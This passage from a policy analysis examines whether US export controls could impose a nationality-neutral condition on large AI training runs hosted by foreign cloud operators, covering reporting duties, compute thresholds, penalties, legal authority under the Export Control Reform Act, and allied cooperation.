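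4. The operator must report each covered run to BIS before it starts, and refuse the run if the declaration or evidence is missing. If it discovers an undeclared run, it must stop the work and tell BIS within 72 hours. It must pass on any report from the developer of stolen weights or loss of control over the model by the same deadline.
5. The operator must keep the declarations and usage records for five years. An outside assessor must compare them every year, and US officials may inspect them.

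The first clause counts compute as New York does, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York also covers a developer that "intends to use" enough compute, so its duties can begin before the run reaches the threshold. It also treats a group acting together as one person. Without that rule, one company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and pass it to a partner, which could add 2 × 10²⁵, and neither would have used 10²⁶. The draft counts the model's total compute, so it would cover the partner's work.

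The lower figure in the second clause, 10²⁵ operations, is the EU's threshold, used here only to decide whom to ask. An H100 at its highest speed, with 8-bit numbers, needs about 1.4 million hours to perform that many operations. The Singapore start-up that rented 2,000 chips from March to August used about 8.8 million chip-hours, so it would have to answer. It could not have reached 10²⁶ operations on those chips alone, but it might also have been using another provider.

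A low threshold also makes it harder to avoid the question by splitting a run. At 40 percent of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 1.4 million chip-hours produce about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, so a developer would have to divide a covered run among about fifty operators to stay below the threshold at each. However, some customers with no interest in large models would have to sign a form. The Omani company's 8,000 chips provide enough hours for at most fifty such customers a year.

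The draft leaves out the $500 million revenue test. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would cost about $280 million, which a start-up with no revenue could raise from investors. The revenue test spares small companies the cost of writing safety frameworks, but few companies that can pay for such a run need that relief.

The third clause has a timing problem because an operator has to decide whether to allow a training run before there is a model to test, when the only available evidence is a plan. The test summary would arrive after the customer had copied the weights, so the operator could use it only as a reason to refuse the next run. California and New York avoid this problem by concentrating on release, and New York lets a developer publish its report on the same day as the model.

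The 72-hour reporting deadline comes from New York, but the definition of an incident has to be wider. New York counts theft of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. BIS considered a single theft extremely harmful, so the draft requires a report of the theft itself, even if no one is hurt.

BIS would also have to say that the condition applies to training regardless of what the developer plans to do with the finished model, because its January 2025 standard left unclear whether the exemption for published weights covered the training run.

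### Three developers

Suppose three developers each ask the French cloud company with data centers in Japan and India for the computing power to train a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. One is American, one is Emirati, and one is Chinese-owned, with its headquarters in Singapore and its parent in Beijing. The table shows the outcome for each under paragraph 7, assuming BIS gave no special permission, and under the draft alone.

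| Developer | Paragraph 7, Japan | Paragraph 7, India | Draft, either site, with evidence | Draft, either site, without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Allowed | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Emirati | Refused | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Chinese-owned | Refused | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

In Japan, an Emirati developer with good safeguards could go ahead, while a US developer without them would be refused for the first time. In India, all three could train if they had the evidence. Developers without it would still be refused, but they could fix the problem without moving their headquarters.

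The Chinese-owned developer would gain much less in practice. To finish the run in 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed, it would need about 58,500 H100s, or about 77 times the limit in the November 2026 rule. The French company would need a license to supply that much computing power. BIS could keep this license requirement alongside a neutral condition, as a separate rule about who may rent chips. The neutral condition would then affect the Chinese-owned developer only if BIS granted the license, in which case the developer would have to meet the same safety requirements as everyone else.

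The same rule would burden the three developers differently. OpenAI and Anthropic already have to register in New York and publish safety frameworks, so the US developer may have most of the documents ready. The Emirati developer might have to write its first framework and find an assessor. The Chinese-owned developer would also have to give its training plans to the agency that restricts its parent's access to chips.

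### What the developer would have to provide

Neither version of the program required operators to collect the following from a developer:

- the planned total for the model, including earlier training and work elsewhere;
- evidence of safeguards, before and after the run;
- prompt notice if someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of the model;
- consent for the operator to share this information with officials and assessors.

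Paragraph 7 could not have worked without the first item. It allowed an operator to fine-tune a covered model using up to 25 percent of the model's original training compute, so the operator had to know the original figure, which only the developer could supply. BIS made the operator responsible for staying within the limit but did not require anyone to give the operator that figure.

Developers will regard much of this as secret. Competitors can infer from a planned total how ambitious the next model is, and some operators sell models of their own. New York's law offers a partial solution by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, provided they describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer could similarly give the operator the size of the run and the assessor's statement, and show the technical details only to the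 assessor.

### Records, audits and revocable access

The best argument for adapting the old program is that much of the paperwork already existed. Paragraph 11 of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) standard required operators to monitor compliance continuously, keep records for five years and notify BIS of any failure. Paragraph 15 required logs covering fine-tuning. If BIS replaced paragraph 7 with the draft, these general duties would apply to the new text without further changes.

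The logs can show that a customer used 10 million chip-hours, but not that it was continuing a run that had started elsewhere. The declarations could provide that information because they would all go to BIS. If a developer told an operator in Japan that it was also using one in Norway, BIS could check whether the Norwegian operator had reported the same run. If the developer concealed the second operator from the first, BIS would have one report and no match. Officials might then have to rely on noticing that the declared compute looked too small for the model that eventually appeared.

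Although operators know how to judge identity and not the safety of a model, the draft asks them only to check that the documents exist and cover the right run. A bank can similarly require audited accounts from a borrower without doing the audit itself. But relying on documents makes the condition only as reliable as the assessor and the framework. New York lets each developer choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a developer could set them very high, follow its framework and receive a favorable statement.

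The assessors in the January 2025 standard had experience with cloud security, which qualifies them to examine how weights are protected but not to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. New York has started to build expertise in evaluating models. Its new center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' frameworks. BIS could accept assessments from centers like this, but the program never included such an assessor, and it would be the hardest part to add.

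Another objection is that the program approved an operator once, while the danger of a training run depends on the particular model. An operator could win approval with a hospital group as its main customer and host a run of 10²⁷ operations two years later. To address this, the draft requires a report for each run, and there would not be many. At 40 percent of peak speed, the Omani company's 8,000 H100s would need a year to perform 10²⁶ operations. Even an NVEU at its 2027 limit of about 320,000 H100s could complete at most about forty runs of that size in a year.

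BIS could read forty reports from an operator, but judging forty safety plans would take far more work. If BIS had to approve each run in advance, the authorization would become a system of individual training licenses, and the operator would lose the speed that made the authorization worth having. The draft therefore lets a run begin once the operator has reported it and has the evidence, so a run with complete but unconvincing paperwork could start before anyone at BIS had read it.

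The program's greatest advantage over the state laws is its penalty. In New York, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, about a third of one percent of the $280 million in the earlier example. Under paragraph 19 of the January 2025 standard, BIS could revoke an operator's status in one country or worldwide and deny it further chips. An operator that expected to keep buying chips would have a strong reason to insist that its customers provide their documents.

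Revocation would also hurt customers that had done nothing wrong. The hospital group in Muscat could keep using the chips already installed, but it might have to wait for new ones because another customer had lied about a training run. At least on paper, the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed BIS to revoke only part of an authorization, so it could withdraw permission to host covered runs without affecting the rest of the operator's business.

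A milder penalty of this kind would be more credible because officials could use it without cutting off a whole data center's supply. Alternatives such as the Entity List are blunter. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, and six other Southeast Asian companies to that list.

Either penalty falls on the operator, even when the developer broke its promise. The developer could take its next run to another approved operator, which would have no reason to know about the earlier run. BIS could close this gap by listing developers that have not supplied the required evidence and telling all approved operators to refuse their covered runs until they do. Developers would be listed for what they had done, so one from California could be listed as easily as one from Abu Dhabi.

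## Does US export law have the authority and reach for a neutral training rule?

The draft condition in the previous section would work only if BIS had the legal power to impose it and operators had a reason to accept it. BIS gets most of its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. The Act contains nothing about how people may train AI models, so BIS would have to justify a training rule under a law about shipments.

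### What Congress wanted export controls to do

In the preamble to the October 2024 rule, BIS gave two reasons for controlling advanced chips. It wrote that foreign adversaries wanted them for military uses, such as faster planning, radar and jamming. It also wrote that advanced models could spread dangerous capabilities "by lowering the barrier" to developing cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The military reason depends on whose army benefits, but a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen is about as dangerous whether a company in Paris or Shenzhen trains it.

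In November 2026, BIS again cited a mix of concerns: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and threats to the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Only the last concern depends on a rival state, but BIS applied the new data-center control only to computing power for restricted-country companies.

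Congress listed the purposes of export controls in the Act's statement of policy. Some would support a condition on every large training run better than others:

| Purpose in the Act | Could it support a neutral condition? |
|---|---|
| Keep items from use in spreading weapons of mass destruction | Yes, if large models make such weapons easier to build |
| Keep items from use in terrorism or in disrupting critical infrastructure | Yes, if large models make attacks easier |
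| Keep items out of military programs that could threaten the United States or its allies | Only for some countries |
| Preserve American military superiority | No, because it depends on who gets ahead |
| Carry out US foreign policy, including protection of human rights | Possibly, if limits on training became part of that policy |
| Carry out international commitments | Only if the United States signed an agreement on training |

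Under section 744.4 of the EAR, BIS already requires a license if an exporter knows that its goods will help make chemical or biological weapons in any country, including an ally. A neutral training rule could take the same form, with a training run above 10²⁶ operations as the restricted use.

However, the link to weapons would be much weaker. Section 744.4 applies when someone is making a weapon and the exporter knows it. A company training a large chatbot usually intends no harm, and the danger comes later, if the model turns out to have dangerous abilities and someone misuses them. An operator could argue that BIS's authority from Congress to restrict chips used to make weapons does not extend to chips used to make a product that a stranger might later use to make a weapon.

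BIS could answer that many of its controls work this way. It requires licenses for advanced chips because of what buyers might do with them, without proof that any particular chip will end up in a weapons program. It used the same reasoning in January 2025, when it treated the use of 10²⁶ operations in training as a sign that a model could have dangerous abilities. This seems a reasonable defense of a requirement to produce evidence, but a weaker defense of a ban on all large training runs.

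Congress also told the government to use export controls only after considering their effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary. These limits favor a narrow condition. Requiring developers to protect their weights and test whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks would serve purposes listed in the table. Requiring them to report any loss of control over a model would be harder to justify unless BIS could connect the loss to an attack or a weapon. BIS would have no obvious basis for a condition on biased answers or consumer fraud.

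The foreign-policy purpose is broader, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes growing use of export controls for foreign policy rather than mainly for national security. But officials have usually described the purpose of the chip rules in terms of which countries get the technology. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary who issued the January 2025 rule, said it would keep the most advanced AI from "our foreign adversaries" while sharing the benefits with partners, Export Compliance Daily reported. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November 2026 rule because the chips were "not for sale to our foremost enemy" (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). BIS could lawfully act for a different purpose, but it would need a record of reasons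 that also covers Japanese and American developers.

### Is renting out computing power an export?

For years BIS advised that a company selling computing power falls outside the EAR because it is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale quotes this language and calls it widely cited. Cloud companies have built their compliance systems on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

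BIS seemed to hold the same view in October 2023. It wrote that its rules might let China rent the equivalent of a supercomputer, and that it was still evaluating "how it may approach this through a regulatory response." Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, writing on Mondaq in May 2025, took this as an admission that the chip rules did not cover rentals. Also in October 2023, BIS wrote the control on chips "for an entity" based in a restricted country. It now says that control has always covered a data center that works mainly for such a company.

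The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers' identities supports the same conclusion, because BIS based it on the president's emergency powers over transactions with foreigners rather than on the 2018 Act. Those powers would not have supported a neutral rule, since they do not cover an American customer renting from an American company.

BIS has a better argument for its new data-center control than for its account of the past. Section 744.24 mainly requires a license to supply chips to a data center that will use them in a certain way, and BIS has regulated the uses of exported goods for decades. BIS treats a new use of chips that have already arrived as a transfer within the country, and the Act supports this by defining a transfer to include a change in an item's end use.

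The officials behind the rule also had a practical reason for it, since a Chinese company that cannot buy 10,000 chips gets nearly the same benefit from renting them in Johor. Controlling shipments alone would leave much of the computing power available. BIS described the rule as bringing remote access into line with its existing controls on physical shipments.

The argument about transfers is open to challenge, however. If a cloud operator's "end use" is renting out chips, signing a new customer does not change it. If the end use is whatever each customer computes, then a change of customer, or even a customer's change of project, might count as a transfer, and cloud companies would make thousands of transfers a day. BIS avoids that result by regulating only one kind of change. A neutral training rule would have to define which change it covers, such as the start of a training run above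 10²⁶ operations.

WilmerHale raises two further doubts. First, section 744.24 also requires operators already above the threshold to get a license within 90 days if they wish to keep serving those customers, but BIS did not identify which prohibition the license would lift. An operator that ships and changes nothing does not seem to be exporting, reexporting or transferring. Second, BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Morrison Foerster is also cautious, calling BIS's statements about older data centers "contestable".

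### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access to the activities BIS may regulate, alongside exports, reexports and transfers, and would let BIS issue licenses and impose penalties for it. Crowell & Moring reports that two Republican and two Democratic senators were backing a Senate version, S. 3519.

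According to WilmerHale, the bill had not become law by 18 November 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it before then.

Opponents can cite the bill's history against BIS, arguing that nobody asks Congress for a power they already have. BIS can reply that agencies often ask Congress to confirm a power to avoid lawsuits, and that courts usually give little weight to bills that did not pass. The size of the House vote shows wide support for controlling Chinese companies' access, but it is little evidence of support for a rule that would also cover Americans.

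A court may not hear this dispute soon. Congress exempted BIS's work under the 2018 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge federal rules. A company could still claim that BIS had gone beyond its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would be suing the agency that decides its license applications. Companies can also object by commenting on the November rule.

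### Why a condition may stand on firmer ground

BIS could avoid much of this dispute by making a training rule a condition of approval. Suppose the Omani company asks for a standing authorization for its 8,000 H100s. Those chips need a license for Oman, and BIS clearly has the power to refuse. BIS could agree on condition that the company report large training runs, and the company could accept or apply for ordinary licenses instead. Because BIS would be regulating the delivery of the chips, it would not have to show that renting is an export.

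BIS has used its control over hardware to influence a service before. In October 2024, before it claimed any direct power over rentals, it listed a limit on computing power among the conditions it might put in an approval letter. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) applies the easier review only if the recipient screens out unauthorized remote users.

Breaking such a condition can also be an offense, because the 2018 Act makes it unlawful to violate a license "or other authorization". Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. At an assumed price of $25,000 per H100, the Omani company's order is worth $200 million, so the highest fine would be about $400 million, compared with New York's limit of $1 million for a developer's first violation. BIS would still have to collect the money from a company in Oman, and if the violation happened two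 years after delivery, a court might disagree with BIS about which transaction the fine should be based on.

A condition has limits too:

- **It binds only those who accepted it.** The operator signs the agreement, but its customers do not. BIS could punish an operator for hosting an undeclared run more easily than it could punish the developer.
- **It has to serve the Act's purposes.** BIS could not use a chip approval to regulate, say, an operator's wages. A condition on training would need the same link to weapons or attacks as a direct rule, although an operator that wanted its chips would be less likely to challenge the link.
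- **It may end early.** Under the October 2024 version, conditions on an item lapsed once the item no longer needed a license for that country. BIS changed the UAE's status in July 2026, and a similar change for Oman could have released the company from its promises.

BIS could put the same condition in an ordinary license without reviving the Data Center VEU. But it would have to repeat the condition in each license, and different orders for the same building could carry different terms.

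### Training runs inside the United States

The Act centers on exports, and chips shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Ohio end up in the United States. An American developer could train a model there with 10²⁷ operations without needing authorization from BIS. Section 744.24 has the same gap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country, and that the new rule refers to foreign data centers. A Beijing firm renting 5,000 H100s in Ohio would therefore be outside the new control, although other rules might apply.

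BIS has two partial ways to regulate activity inside the United States. The first is the Act's authority over activities of US persons, wherever they are, that relate to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or foreign military intelligence. This would cover an American cloud company that knowingly helped a customer design a nerve agent, even if it did the work in Ohio. It would not cover ordinary training, however large the run.

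BIS could also regulate the finished model. Sending weights abroad is an export, and ECCN 4E091 covered weights trained in the United States until BIS removed it. BIS could write a new control that allows developers to send covered weights abroad only after dangerous-capability tests. That would affect American developers that put copies of their models in foreign data centers. But a developer could avoid needing approval by keeping the weights in the United States and serving foreign customers over the internet. The control also would not prevent misuse of a dangerous model within the United States.

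The government relied on a different law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, when it earlier tried to make developers report domestic training runs. Lawmakers have also proposed a lighter approach to American cloud companies than to foreign data centers. In June 2026 Moolenaar and Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

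### Where an authorization is worth having

An operator outside the United States would seek an authorization only where it needed a license. The table shows whether a local company with no owners or customers from restricted countries would need a license for a large order of chips. The January 2025 column describes rules that BIS never enforced.

| Data center | October 2024 | January 2025 | Since November 2026 |
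|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | No | No | No |
| Japan | No | Yes, but buyers could use an exception | No |
| India or Poland | No | Yes | No |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oman | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In October 2024 the authorization was useful in only about twenty countries, roughly the 43 covered countries minus the 22 in group D:5. None of them was a major American ally with a large AI industry. The January 2025 text covered the whole world, and BIS could attach conditions to each of its license exceptions, which King & Spalding called "off-ramps". BIS used one of them to limit rented training in favored countries.

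The November 2026 rules would leave large gaps in what a neutral condition covers. For example, the French cloud company with data centers in Japan and India needs no license in either country, so it would have no reason to accept the draft condition. Its American and Emirati customers could train models with 2 × 10²⁶ operations without showing anyone their safety plans. The company would need a license to host the Chinese-owned developer as well. BIS could then attach the condition and even extend it to every customer in the data center, but the company would have accepted it only because it wanted a Chinese customer.

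The rules also treat operators in the same city differently. A Malaysian company in Johor needs a license for its chips, while an American company there does not, provided that someone files monthly reports. If BIS gave the Malaysian company an authorization with a training condition, a developer that wanted to avoid the paperwork could rent from the American company instead. The condition would then favor American operators even if it treated all customers alike. BIS could fix this by adding the same condition to the American company's exemption, which already depends on reporting.

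BIS would have to choose between these problems and the ones it had in January 2025. A worldwide license requirement would give every large operator a reason to want an authorization, but it would also bring back the rule that drew protests from industry and American allies. A use-based control like section 744.24 that depended on a training threshold instead of where the customer is headquartered would also cover every foreign country, and honest operators with no large training runs would need no license. Its weakness would be legal, since BIS would again have to argue that changing the use of chips already delivered counts as a transfer.

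### Could operators buy their chips elsewhere?

A condition is only as strong as the operator's need for American chips. In its comments on the January 2025 rule, the American chip industry warned that strict terms would send buyers to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Sheppard Mullin's lawyers wrote on Mondaq that cloud companies in Southeast Asia want to sell to Chinese customers, the largest in the region, and would consider Huawei chips if that let them do so.

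This is a serious problem for the November 2026 rule and a smaller one for a neutral training condition. An operator in Johor that earns most of its money from Chinese companies could lose much of its business under section 744.24. Under the draft condition it could keep all its customers, and only those planning very large runs would have to provide documents. Few operators would give up the most widely used chips to spare one or two customers that requirement. The exception would be an operator whose main customer planned such a run and was unwilling to disclose it.

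BIS has also made the alternatives to American chips riskier. It warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate the EAR. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that the November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chips made at foreign factories. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also kept the rule that brings advanced chips made abroad with American technology under the EAR, whatever their destination. A European or Taiwanese competitor to Nvidia could therefore face the same conditions, which leaves Chinese suppliers as the main way to avoid them.

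Chip makers' objection to uncertainty is stronger than their objection to paperwork. A company that buys an H100 expects to use it for years, and since November 2026 changing how it uses the chip can require new permission. If BIS added a training threshold and then lowered it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, buyers would face new obligations on chips they had already bought. BIS could reduce this problem by promising to apply threshold changes only to chips delivered afterward, but older chips would then be exempt from the stricter rule.

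### Consent abroad and rules at home

BIS also needs the host government's cooperation, because American inspectors cannot enter a building in Muscat without Oman's permission. According to Greenberg Traurig, when BIS reviews licenses for Malaysia and the four other newly added countries, it considers how well each country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate. A government that wants more chips for its companies can therefore gain by allowing inspections.

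A training condition would require more of host countries than helping to prevent smuggling. Counting servers protects an American interest and places little burden on the host, but reports on training runs would show Washington what the host's own companies are developing. Privacy or secrecy laws could also forbid an operator from handing over a customer's plans. Reports could go to the customer's own government first, as Heim and colleagues suggested. In the EU, developers must already notify the European Commission about their largest models, so BIS might have more success accepting proof of that notice than asking for a separate report.

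Resentment is also likely because the United States has no equivalent federal rule for its own developers. A company in Muscat would need a safety framework and an assessor's statement before starting a training run that a competitor in Ohio could start without federal approval. California and New York require some of the same documents, but the federal government is trying to weaken state AI laws. Foreign governments could reasonably suspect that the condition was meant to slow their companies down, especially after the January 2025 rule put friendly countries such as Iceland and Israel in the middle group and, as Sheppard Mullin's lawyers note, gave them no clear path out of it.

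BIS recognized the problem in January 2025, when it promised not to restrict inference abroad without equivalent restrictions at home. It could make the same promise about training, which would make the rule easier for allies to accept. But the condition would then take effect only when Congress passed a law with similar duties for American developers, such as a version of the FRONTIER Act. Feldgoise and Dohmen's advice on the 2024 cloud proposal was to persuade allies to adopt similar rules first. That would also help here, because allied governments could enforce the duties in countries where BIS requires no license.
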